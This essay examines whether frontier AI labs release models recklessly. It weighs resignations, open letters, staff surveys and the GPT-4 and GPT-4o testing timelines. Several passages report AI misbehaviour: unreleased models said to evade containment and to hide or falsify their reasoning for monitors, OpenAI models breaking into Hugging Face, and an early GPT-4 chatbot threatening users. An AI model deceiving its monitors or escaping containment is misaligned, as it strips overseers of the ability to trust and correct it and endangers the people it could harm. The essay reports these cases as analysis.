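# Are AI developers reckless? Claims about haste and hype in AI labs, the evidence, and the effect on safety

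## What does the charge of recklessness claim, and what would count as evidence?

Critics accuse frontier labs of recklessness, meaning that the labs know a model could do serious harm and release it in a hurry anyway. Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of the critics used to work at these companies. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when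 it needs to slow down.

The complaint dates back to at least May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act on human goals and values). He said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). A few weeks later, a group of current and former OpenAI employees described what The Japan Times (2024) called "a culture of recklessness and secrecy" at the company.

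People who make this charge tend to make four claims at once, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. The developers have a careless temperament. This is a claim about people, and the evidence for it lies in what they believe and how they behave.
2. They release models too soon. Here the thing to check is mostly dates: which tests had the lab finished, and what had they found, on the day it let people use the model?
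3. Hype drives their decisions. Hype means claims or expectations about a technology that run ahead of the evidence for them.
4. The result is less safety. A rushed launch can turn out harmless, and a slow one can still go wrong.

The third claim is easy to muddle because excited talk is widespread in the industry. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, joked that comparing a new model to a nuclear explosion had practically become OpenAI's corporate culture. Enthusiasm is hype only if the evidence doesn't support it, and hype matters to the charge of recklessness only if it changed someone's decision.

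Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, made two of these complaints, one about each lab. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is a complaint about temperament. Coxon thought staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The complaint about Anthropic could be true even if nobody there were careless. If Coxon is right, hiring more cautious staff might help at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic.

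### Recklessness, negligence and justified risk

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without good enough reasons. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonably careful person would have noticed. Justified risk-taking means knowingly taking a risk for good enough reasons.

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If testers tell the chief executive that a stranger can talk the model past its safeguards in an hour, and the chief executive launches it the next day because a rival is launching the day after, that is reckless. If nobody ran the test, although any competent lab would have, and the chief executive sincerely believed that the safeguards held, that is negligent. If the lab ran the test, found the weakness, and gave the model only to a few companies that wanted to repair their own software, while watching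 how they used it, some harm might still follow, but the lab would have a decent case that the risk was worth taking.

The victims could suffer the same harm in all three versions. The reckless launch differs from the negligent one in what the decision-makers knew. Criminal law makes the same distinction. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (2014), part of the state's penal code, defines a reckless person as one who "is aware of and consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and a criminally negligent person as one who "fails to perceive" such a risk. In both cases, the person must also depart grossly from what a reasonable person would do.

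In civil cases, the distinction affects how much a developer may have to pay. Frontier developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care in developing, storing and releasing their systems, as an article in Lawfare explains, and they may have to pay for physical harm or property damage if they breach it. Punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant, require malicious or reckless conduct, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

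It is hard to establish what a company knew. An engineer may know that a safeguard fails while the executive who approves the launch does not, so it is more useful to ask who knew what, and when. Companies also have an incentive not to find out. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. A lab that skips a test has no result showing that it knew of a risk, so on paper it looks negligent rather than reckless. It therefore matters whether everyone forgot the test or somebody chose not to run it. Avoiding a test because someone suspects what it would show comes close to recklessness.

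Frontier labs can't plausibly claim ignorance of the general dangers, since they publish lists of them. Much of the argument is therefore about whether the labs are justified in proceeding despite those dangers. Coxon attributed to Anthropic the theory that no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely if it got there first. That could be a real justification, but every competitor can make the same argument about its rivals.

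### From training to release

A release decision is a decision to let more people use a model or to allow its use for more purposes. The new users may be the public or the lab's own staff, so a model can go through several release decisions before any customer can use it.

Researchers first build what Ramakrishnan calls the baseline model. They feed enormous amounts of text to a network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights until it predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. Engineers can also connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions.

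Labs then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, although they also test during training and after release. Safety staff run many of these tests, sometimes with outside testers. A test has to draw out the model's full ability, because a half-hearted attempt to get dangerous help from a model will make it look safer than it is.

A critic who looks only at public launch dates will miss internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab before or instead of public release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that harm can arise even when a company never offers a model to outsiders. Internal deployment often overlaps with testing, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, involved OpenAI models in internal tests.

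Haste is riskier when a developer posts a model's weights online than when it keeps them private. Most frontier labs keep the weights private and offer the model through a website or programming interface, so they can monitor use and cut off access. Some limit early access to selected users. A developer that posts the weights online cannot take them back, and anyone with modest skill can then remove the safeguards.

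People disagree about how much testing is enough before launch. Ramakrishnan points out that the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities may only become apparent after release. That supports what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which a lab releases a model, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), objects that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. These points can both be true, in which case the disagreement is over how large a failure outsiders should have to bear so that a lab can learn from it.

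Inside the lab, the researchers who build the model and the safety staff who test it supply the information. Senior executives normally make the decision, and the board is supposed to oversee them. Two documents record parts of the process. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and the lab normally publishes it at release. Robinson's safety reports were system cards. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company commits to putting strong safeguards in place before it deploys such a model.

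Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Outsiders can use these documents to check part of the charge by comparing what a company did with what it had promised. But each company writes its own, and all twelve frameworks provide for revision, so a lab may be able to loosen a rule instead of breaking it. Brundage and colleagues also note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

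### Safety culture and safety climate

Leike's complaint was about "safety culture", a term that comes from the nuclear industry. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the accident and used the term for what had been missing. The operators had disabled safety systems to run a test. In 1992 the group revised its account, putting more of the blame on the reactor's design and finding a deficient safety culture among the Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the plant. The revision is a useful warning for the AI debate because the people nearest to an accident are the easiest to blame, but the habits that led to it may be those of the people who designed or regulated the system.

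Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation acts when safety conflicts with speed or cost. A lab can have excellent written rules and still have a poor safety culture if everyone understands that the launch date always comes first. Safety climate is a narrower term for what staff say about safety priorities at a given time, usually in answer to a questionnaire. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced this kind of measurement in 1980 with a survey of factory workers.

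Safety climate is far easier to measure than safety culture, and it can shift within weeks after a bad launch or a reassuring speech. Safety culture shows in how people act, above all in how they treat someone who asks for a delay. Outsiders rarely see either at AI labs, so some have had to rate the wording of company documents instead, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

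### Which evidence deserves most weight?

For the central question, what decision-makers knew and did, the main kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, strongest first.

1. Outside investigations, provided that the investigators saw internal records and spoke to staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could they rule out serious deception, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit of that kind.
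2. Court filings. Sworn testimony and internal documents can show who knew what. A complaint, such as the one in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), is much weaker, since it gives one side's account before a court has tested it.
3. Company post-mortems, in which a company explains its own failure. Admissions deserve belief because they are costly to make. Omissions are the problem.
4. Leaked messages. They date from the time of the decision, when nobody knew how things would turn out. But whoever leaked them also chose which ones to leak.
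5. Named testimony. The witness has a reputation to lose, and others can reply. It is often thin on detail. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they called OpenAI reckless and offered few particulars. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.
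6. Surveys of staff. These reach people who neither resigned nor leaked anything, but they can't establish what an executive knew before a particular launch.
7. Anonymous testimony. Readers cannot judge the witness or the motive. There may be honest reasons for hiding a name: several serving OpenAI employees endorsed the 2024 letter anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to one of its organisers in OODA Loop's *OpenAI insiders warn of a reckless race for dominance*.

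The order of this list depends on the claim. For claims about safety climate, a good survey is the strongest evidence listed. Several anonymous witnesses may be worth more than one named witness with a general impression if they agree independently or can produce documents.

Even strong evidence can mislead people who know the outcome, because hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants considered the same facts as jurors after a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking precautions. Similarly, an engineer's worried message will look decisive once a model has caused damage. To judge the message fairly, one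 needs to see the other warnings the same manager received that month, including warnings of problems that never happened. The bias can also favour a lab, because a launch without proper tests looks sensible in retrospect if no harm followed.

Much of the public testimony comes from people who resigned, and people who think their employer is careful have less reason to resign or to write an essay about it. News coverage also groups different departures together. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* covered several in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic gave no specific reason for leaving, and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI objected to the company's advertising strategy. Neither case is clear evidence of hasty releases.

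爱范儿 reported that some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request is fair, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Critics who still own shares stand to lose money by speaking, a risk that no longer constrains those who have sold.

Those who stay are also a selected group, since some are content and others may keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares. This makes criticism from current staff especially valuable. After Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers who stayed at the company publicly confirmed parts of the account. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter is some evidence that worry isn't limited to disaffected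 staff. It is weaker evidence of recklessness, because a person can want the whole industry to slow down and still think their own employer is careful.

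## What are AI developers said to be like, and what do they believe about the risks?

Critics disagree about what is wrong with AI developers. Some former employees say that their colleagues knew the danger but were in too much of a hurry to act on it. Other critics say that developers underestimate the danger, or that they exaggerate it to make their products look powerful. Developers mostly describe themselves as the careful ones. Surveys, open letters and a private memo give some idea of which of these descriptions are accurate.

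### A product company in a race

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he blamed its leaders, with whom he had long disagreed about the company's "core priorities". But he also seems to have thought that ordinary staff took the technology too lightly. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he told them to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with more gravity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the safety team with Leike and left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Sutskever knew the company as well as Leike did, but people's farewell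 messages are often kinder than their real views.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told The New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. OpenAI told the newspaper it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). If he was right, OpenAI had lost many of its most worried people, but the figure doesn't show how careful the remaining staff were.

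William Saunders, a researcher on Leike's team, resigned in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI. In July 2024 he said on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast that while there he had sometimes asked himself whether the company's path was more like the Apollo programme's or the Titanic's, and had decided it was the Titanic's. He said NASA's engineers tried to predict what could go wrong and had enough backup to bring the Apollo 13 crew home after an explosion in space, while the Titanic's owners wanted bigger ships than their competitors had, and the ship sailed with too few lifeboats.

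Apollo was also a race, and haste contributed to the fire that killed three astronauts in 1967, after which NASA redesigned the spacecraft. Saunders's complaint is therefore mainly about whether OpenAI had prepared for its safeguards to fail, and less about speed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closest to answering it in their longer reply to Leike. They wrote that nobody can imagine every future scenario, so the company needs rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Learning from failures in this way works only if the early ones are small enough to survive.

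Steven Adler, who led safety work for OpenAI's product launches and left in late 2024, put more of the blame on competition between labs. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab knew how to align AGI. He wrote that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would face rivals that cut corners, "and this pushes all to speed up". In an example of this pressure, Altman said on the day Adler published this that OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Nolan reports.

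By November 2026 Adler had turned his attention to Anthropic. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports him saying that many researchers he knows think it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Adler was passing on the opinions of people he didn't name. Their opinion might also have little to do with carelessness, because the company closest to building a dangerous system could be the most likely to cause such a disaster even if it were the most careful one.

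All four witnesses gave their names, but they worked on safety or governance at one company, and Leike and Saunders were on the same team. Their accounts therefore support each other less than four independent ones would. The accounts are also weak evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Alchemists

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the problem is the state of the science. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare AI developers to alchemists, who had recipes that sometimes worked but no theory of why. Developers know how to train capable models, but nobody can predict from the billions of numbers inside a model how it will behave in a new situation.

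Yudkowsky and Soares accuse developers of unfounded optimism about closing that gap. One of their examples is Elon Musk's idea that an AI built to seek the truth would keep humans around because we are interesting. People in young fields are often too optimistic, and they normally fail, learn from it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine much smarter than us would not allow a second attempt.

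Developers reply that a field needs experiments to stop being alchemy. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that researchers need the most capable models to find out which safety methods work on them. This argument depends on whether lessons from today's models will carry over to models that can outwit their testers. Some people inside the labs also doubt that they will. One researcher predicted that smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing schemes would then "go out the window" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

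### Believers and salespeople

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think developers greatly exaggerate what they have built. In *The AI Con* (2025) they argue that "AI" is a marketing term, and that chatbots string together plausible text without understanding any of it. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction both make the product sound immensely powerful and draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as the exploitation of workers. If they are right, a lab's warnings about its own technology are a form of hype.

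The journalist Karen Hao is more willing to treat the developers' beliefs as sincere. *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, describes those beliefs as close to a religion. At one company retreat, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that had deceived its makers. He had also led colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI", the phrase Leike used in his farewell. Hao argues that this faith also serves the company's interests, because a mission to save humanity can justify collecting almost any amount of data, money and power. OpenAI refused to cooperate with the book. Before it came out, Altman complained, without naming Hao, that some people were intent on twisting things.

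Bender and Hanna's view of the technology has held up poorly. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A system that only produced plausible-looking text could not have done that.

Their suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, since a warning can be both true and good for business. But a 2022 internal memo counts against it. Before Anthropic had released a product, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance of AGI leading to the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". The Washington Post reported the memo from court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reprints the passage. Amodei wasn't addressing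 customers, but such a memo can still unite employees, so it fits Hao's account, in which the beliefs are both sincere and convenient, better than Bender and Hanna's.

### Careful people doing dangerous work

Many developers say that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so careful people had better build it. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. OpenAI had started for similar reasons. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned the industry against moving fast and breaking things.

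A former Anthropic employee gave The Washington Post a less flattering version, saying that staff "put on our capes" and reason that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". This reasoning has no stopping point, because anyone who believes it can treat each increase in their own power as a gain for safety. Amodei did name a limit when Anthropic went public in November 2026, promising to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

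Some developers don't see the work as dangerous. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S."

### What surveys of researchers have found

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. Around 70% wanted society to prioritize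 safety research more.

The survey shows that someone can expect AI to go well and still see a serious risk of disaster. But it is poor evidence about frontier labs, because only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and many were academics who had never taken part in a release decision.

Severin Field surveyed a smaller group of 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and tested how well they knew the arguments. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. That gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's charge of unfounded optimism, but it doesn't prove that learning the arguments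 makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults in 2024 and published the results in 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But more than half of each group had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

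*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic that compared its own staff with the public. In it, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

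*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), describes the method. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel in August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department, perhaps a quarter of its workforce, and did not weight their answers. The public could answer "don't know", and the 39% excludes those who did. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the figure rose to 44%.

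The 91% is not evidence of carelessness, because the questions covered capabilities and the economy, and none of the reported findings measures concern about catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to do Nobel-level science within four years has more reason to fear it than someone who expects a slightly better chatbot. In both groups, those who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Whether the staff's forecasts are hype depends on how well the evidence supports them. The staff work with the most capable models every day, but they also have a financial interest in believing that those models will keep improving.

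### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, lab employees warned in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

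*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. So did Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic weeks later.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed the letter by that evening. Most employees had not signed, but many may never have been asked, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. He notes that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

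The signatories held different views of the danger, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Seventy of them left comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely but the chance of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned one would be better than a panicked one. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters", a concern similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about alchemy.

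A few current employees have commented on haste under their own names, which makes them better witnesses than most. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but had seen it put "pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to the race. None of them described a specific case of a lab cutting corners.

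Soares thought the letter understated the danger. It opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares asked readers to imagine engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing. The authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed if the engineers issued a joint statement about better commutes. Mowshowitz thought parts of this criticism were too harsh, because vaguer wording let people with different fears sign the same text.

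OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up little by endorsing the request, since neither had to delay anything. Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some people may also have signed out of alarm, because OpenAI had revealed only a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

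### Doubts about unreleased models

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He is an unusually good witness because he is senior, still works there, and is responsible for keeping the models safe. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers, that safety was falling behind while companies raced. But Hubinger was sharing an essay about slowing frontier AI development by Amodei, his chief executive, and agreeing with him in public takes less courage than contradicting him. Hubinger was also describing a trend, and did not say that Anthropic had already released something unsafe.

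Mills's 24 November report for Axios draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. They said that in tests the models had become difficult or impossible to contain, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

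Employees who understood what releasing these models would mean also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several people at frontier labs felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

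Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and their disagreement about remedies suggests that nobody had coached them. However, they were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many worked at the companies or what share of staff "many employees" represents. Bender and Hanna's suspicion applies here too, since Anthropic had joined the stock market five days earlier, and calling a product too powerful to sell flatters the company that made it. Still, the employees mainly accused their own executives, which makes promotion a less likely motive. The report is good evidence that fear of the unreleased models was common enough to cause serious argument, but weak evidence about what executives will do, because the staff were describing a decision that nobody had yet made.

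### Do executives believe something different?

Executives and researchers say much the same things about risk in public. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as TIME reported. Musk, who runs xAI, has often put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the document it published before selling shares.

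Staff complain that executives don't act on these beliefs. Leike said this about OpenAI's leaders in 2024, and the employees who spoke to Axios feared it in 2026. The worry is plausible because executives hear from investors and customers every day, while safety researchers mostly don't. But almost all the evidence comes from the researchers' side. Surveys don't isolate the few dozen people who approve launches, so the best guide to their priorities is their past decisions.

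Researchers aren't one group either. The job title "researcher" may cover both the person who trains a model to be more capable and the person who looks for its flaws. Safety specialists have a professional reason to see danger, and they issue most of the public warnings.

### Who joins and who leaves

People decide whether to work at a frontier lab partly based on their views about AI, so the views of its staff are not a fair sample of informed opinion. Those who think the technology is mostly hype have little reason to apply other than the salary, and those who think it will probably kill everyone may refuse to work there.

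Suppose a large group of equally well-informed researchers give estimates of the chance of catastrophe that are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent, and everyone above 20 percent turns down a job at a lab. The group's average estimate is 25 percent, but the average among those who take the job is 10 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind or ignored any evidence. The lab would look complacent to outsiders, and its staff would find that nearly all their colleagues shared their views.

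Selection can also favor people who worry about AI. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Their worry was a reason to join. The company put recruits through a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs, and one hiring manager told a rejected candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. Such screening can keep out people who don't care about safety, as well as people who do care but think Anthropic's plan is wrong.

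Resignations then change the mix of staff again. Several of OpenAI's more worried employees left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Leike moved there in 2024. Each departure may have left OpenAI's staff a little less worried on average, even if no one who stayed became less careful. Growth may be having a similar effect at Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees. Former staff told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

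The letter's uneven support fits this pattern. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that Anthropic makes more careful decisions. The difference could reflect whom each company hired, how well the organisers knew people there, or the fact that Anthropic's chief executive had signed.

### Does knowing the risk make it worse?

Many developers believe their work could end in catastrophe but continue anyway. Critics see this as the most damning fact, because recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk. Amodei's memo includes a numerical estimate of that risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that even the chief executives in the race admit that whoever wins has a significant probability of causing human extinction. An engineer who opened a bridge to traffic while believing it had a one in five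 chance of collapsing could hardly plead good intentions, and the people on the bridge would not have agreed to the risk.

Developers can answer that awareness of the danger also makes caution possible, and that the reckless developer is the one who never thought about it. A surgeon who knows that one in ten patients dies during an operation is not reckless to perform it if the patient will otherwise die. Many developers think they are in a similar position, because if they stopped, someone who worries less would build the same thing.

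The developers' defence depends on what their rivals would do without them, just as the surgeon's depends on what would happen without the operation. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a careful lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent if a careless rival builds AGI first and 20 percent if the careful lab does. Joining the race then looks like the right choice only if it doesn't raise the risk itself. If a new competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds 10 points to both figures, the chance becomes 40 percent if the rival wins and 30 percent if the careful lab wins. The careful lab would then have to be certain of winning just to keep the risk no higher than if it had stayed out.

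So a developer who admits the risk has conceded half of the critics' case, and can only argue that taking the risk is justified. If LeCun is wrong about the danger, the natural charge against him is negligence rather than recklessness. Admitting that AI is risky in general also doesn't prove that a developer knew about the risks of a particular launch. A chief executive can believe that AI might destroy humanity in ten years and still release a model without knowing that the safety team hasn't finished its tests.

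## Have AI models been released before their safety tests were finished?

Frontier labs have released several models after very short tests, and a few without publishing any test results at launch. In the best-known cases, no lab has admitted to launching a model while a planned safety test was still running, and the evidence that any did is weak. More often, testers finished in a hurry, or nobody had planned the test that would have caught the problem. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, perhaps only because its staff talk to journalists more.

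### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Critics usually compare recent launches with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had been preparing for the launch since early August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Specialists in various fields tested the model, and OpenAI used their findings to build automatic tests and to train the model to refuse more harmful requests. People involved later told the Financial Times that testers had up to six months. One of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

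Despite this long preparation, a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4 insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had put it into its Bing search engine five weeks before GPT-4's official launch.

OpenAI spent much less time on safety tests for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. In a July 2024 article that the Sun Journal reprinted, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

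A representative of the team responsible for these tests confirmed that they took one week. He said this was long enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. The company and its critics agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough.

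The party is weak evidence of recklessness, because any company has to plan a launch before it knows everything will work. The "fallback plan" the representative described is more informative. In April he had agreed with senior executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version the public got, but the plan did not involve moving the launch date. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

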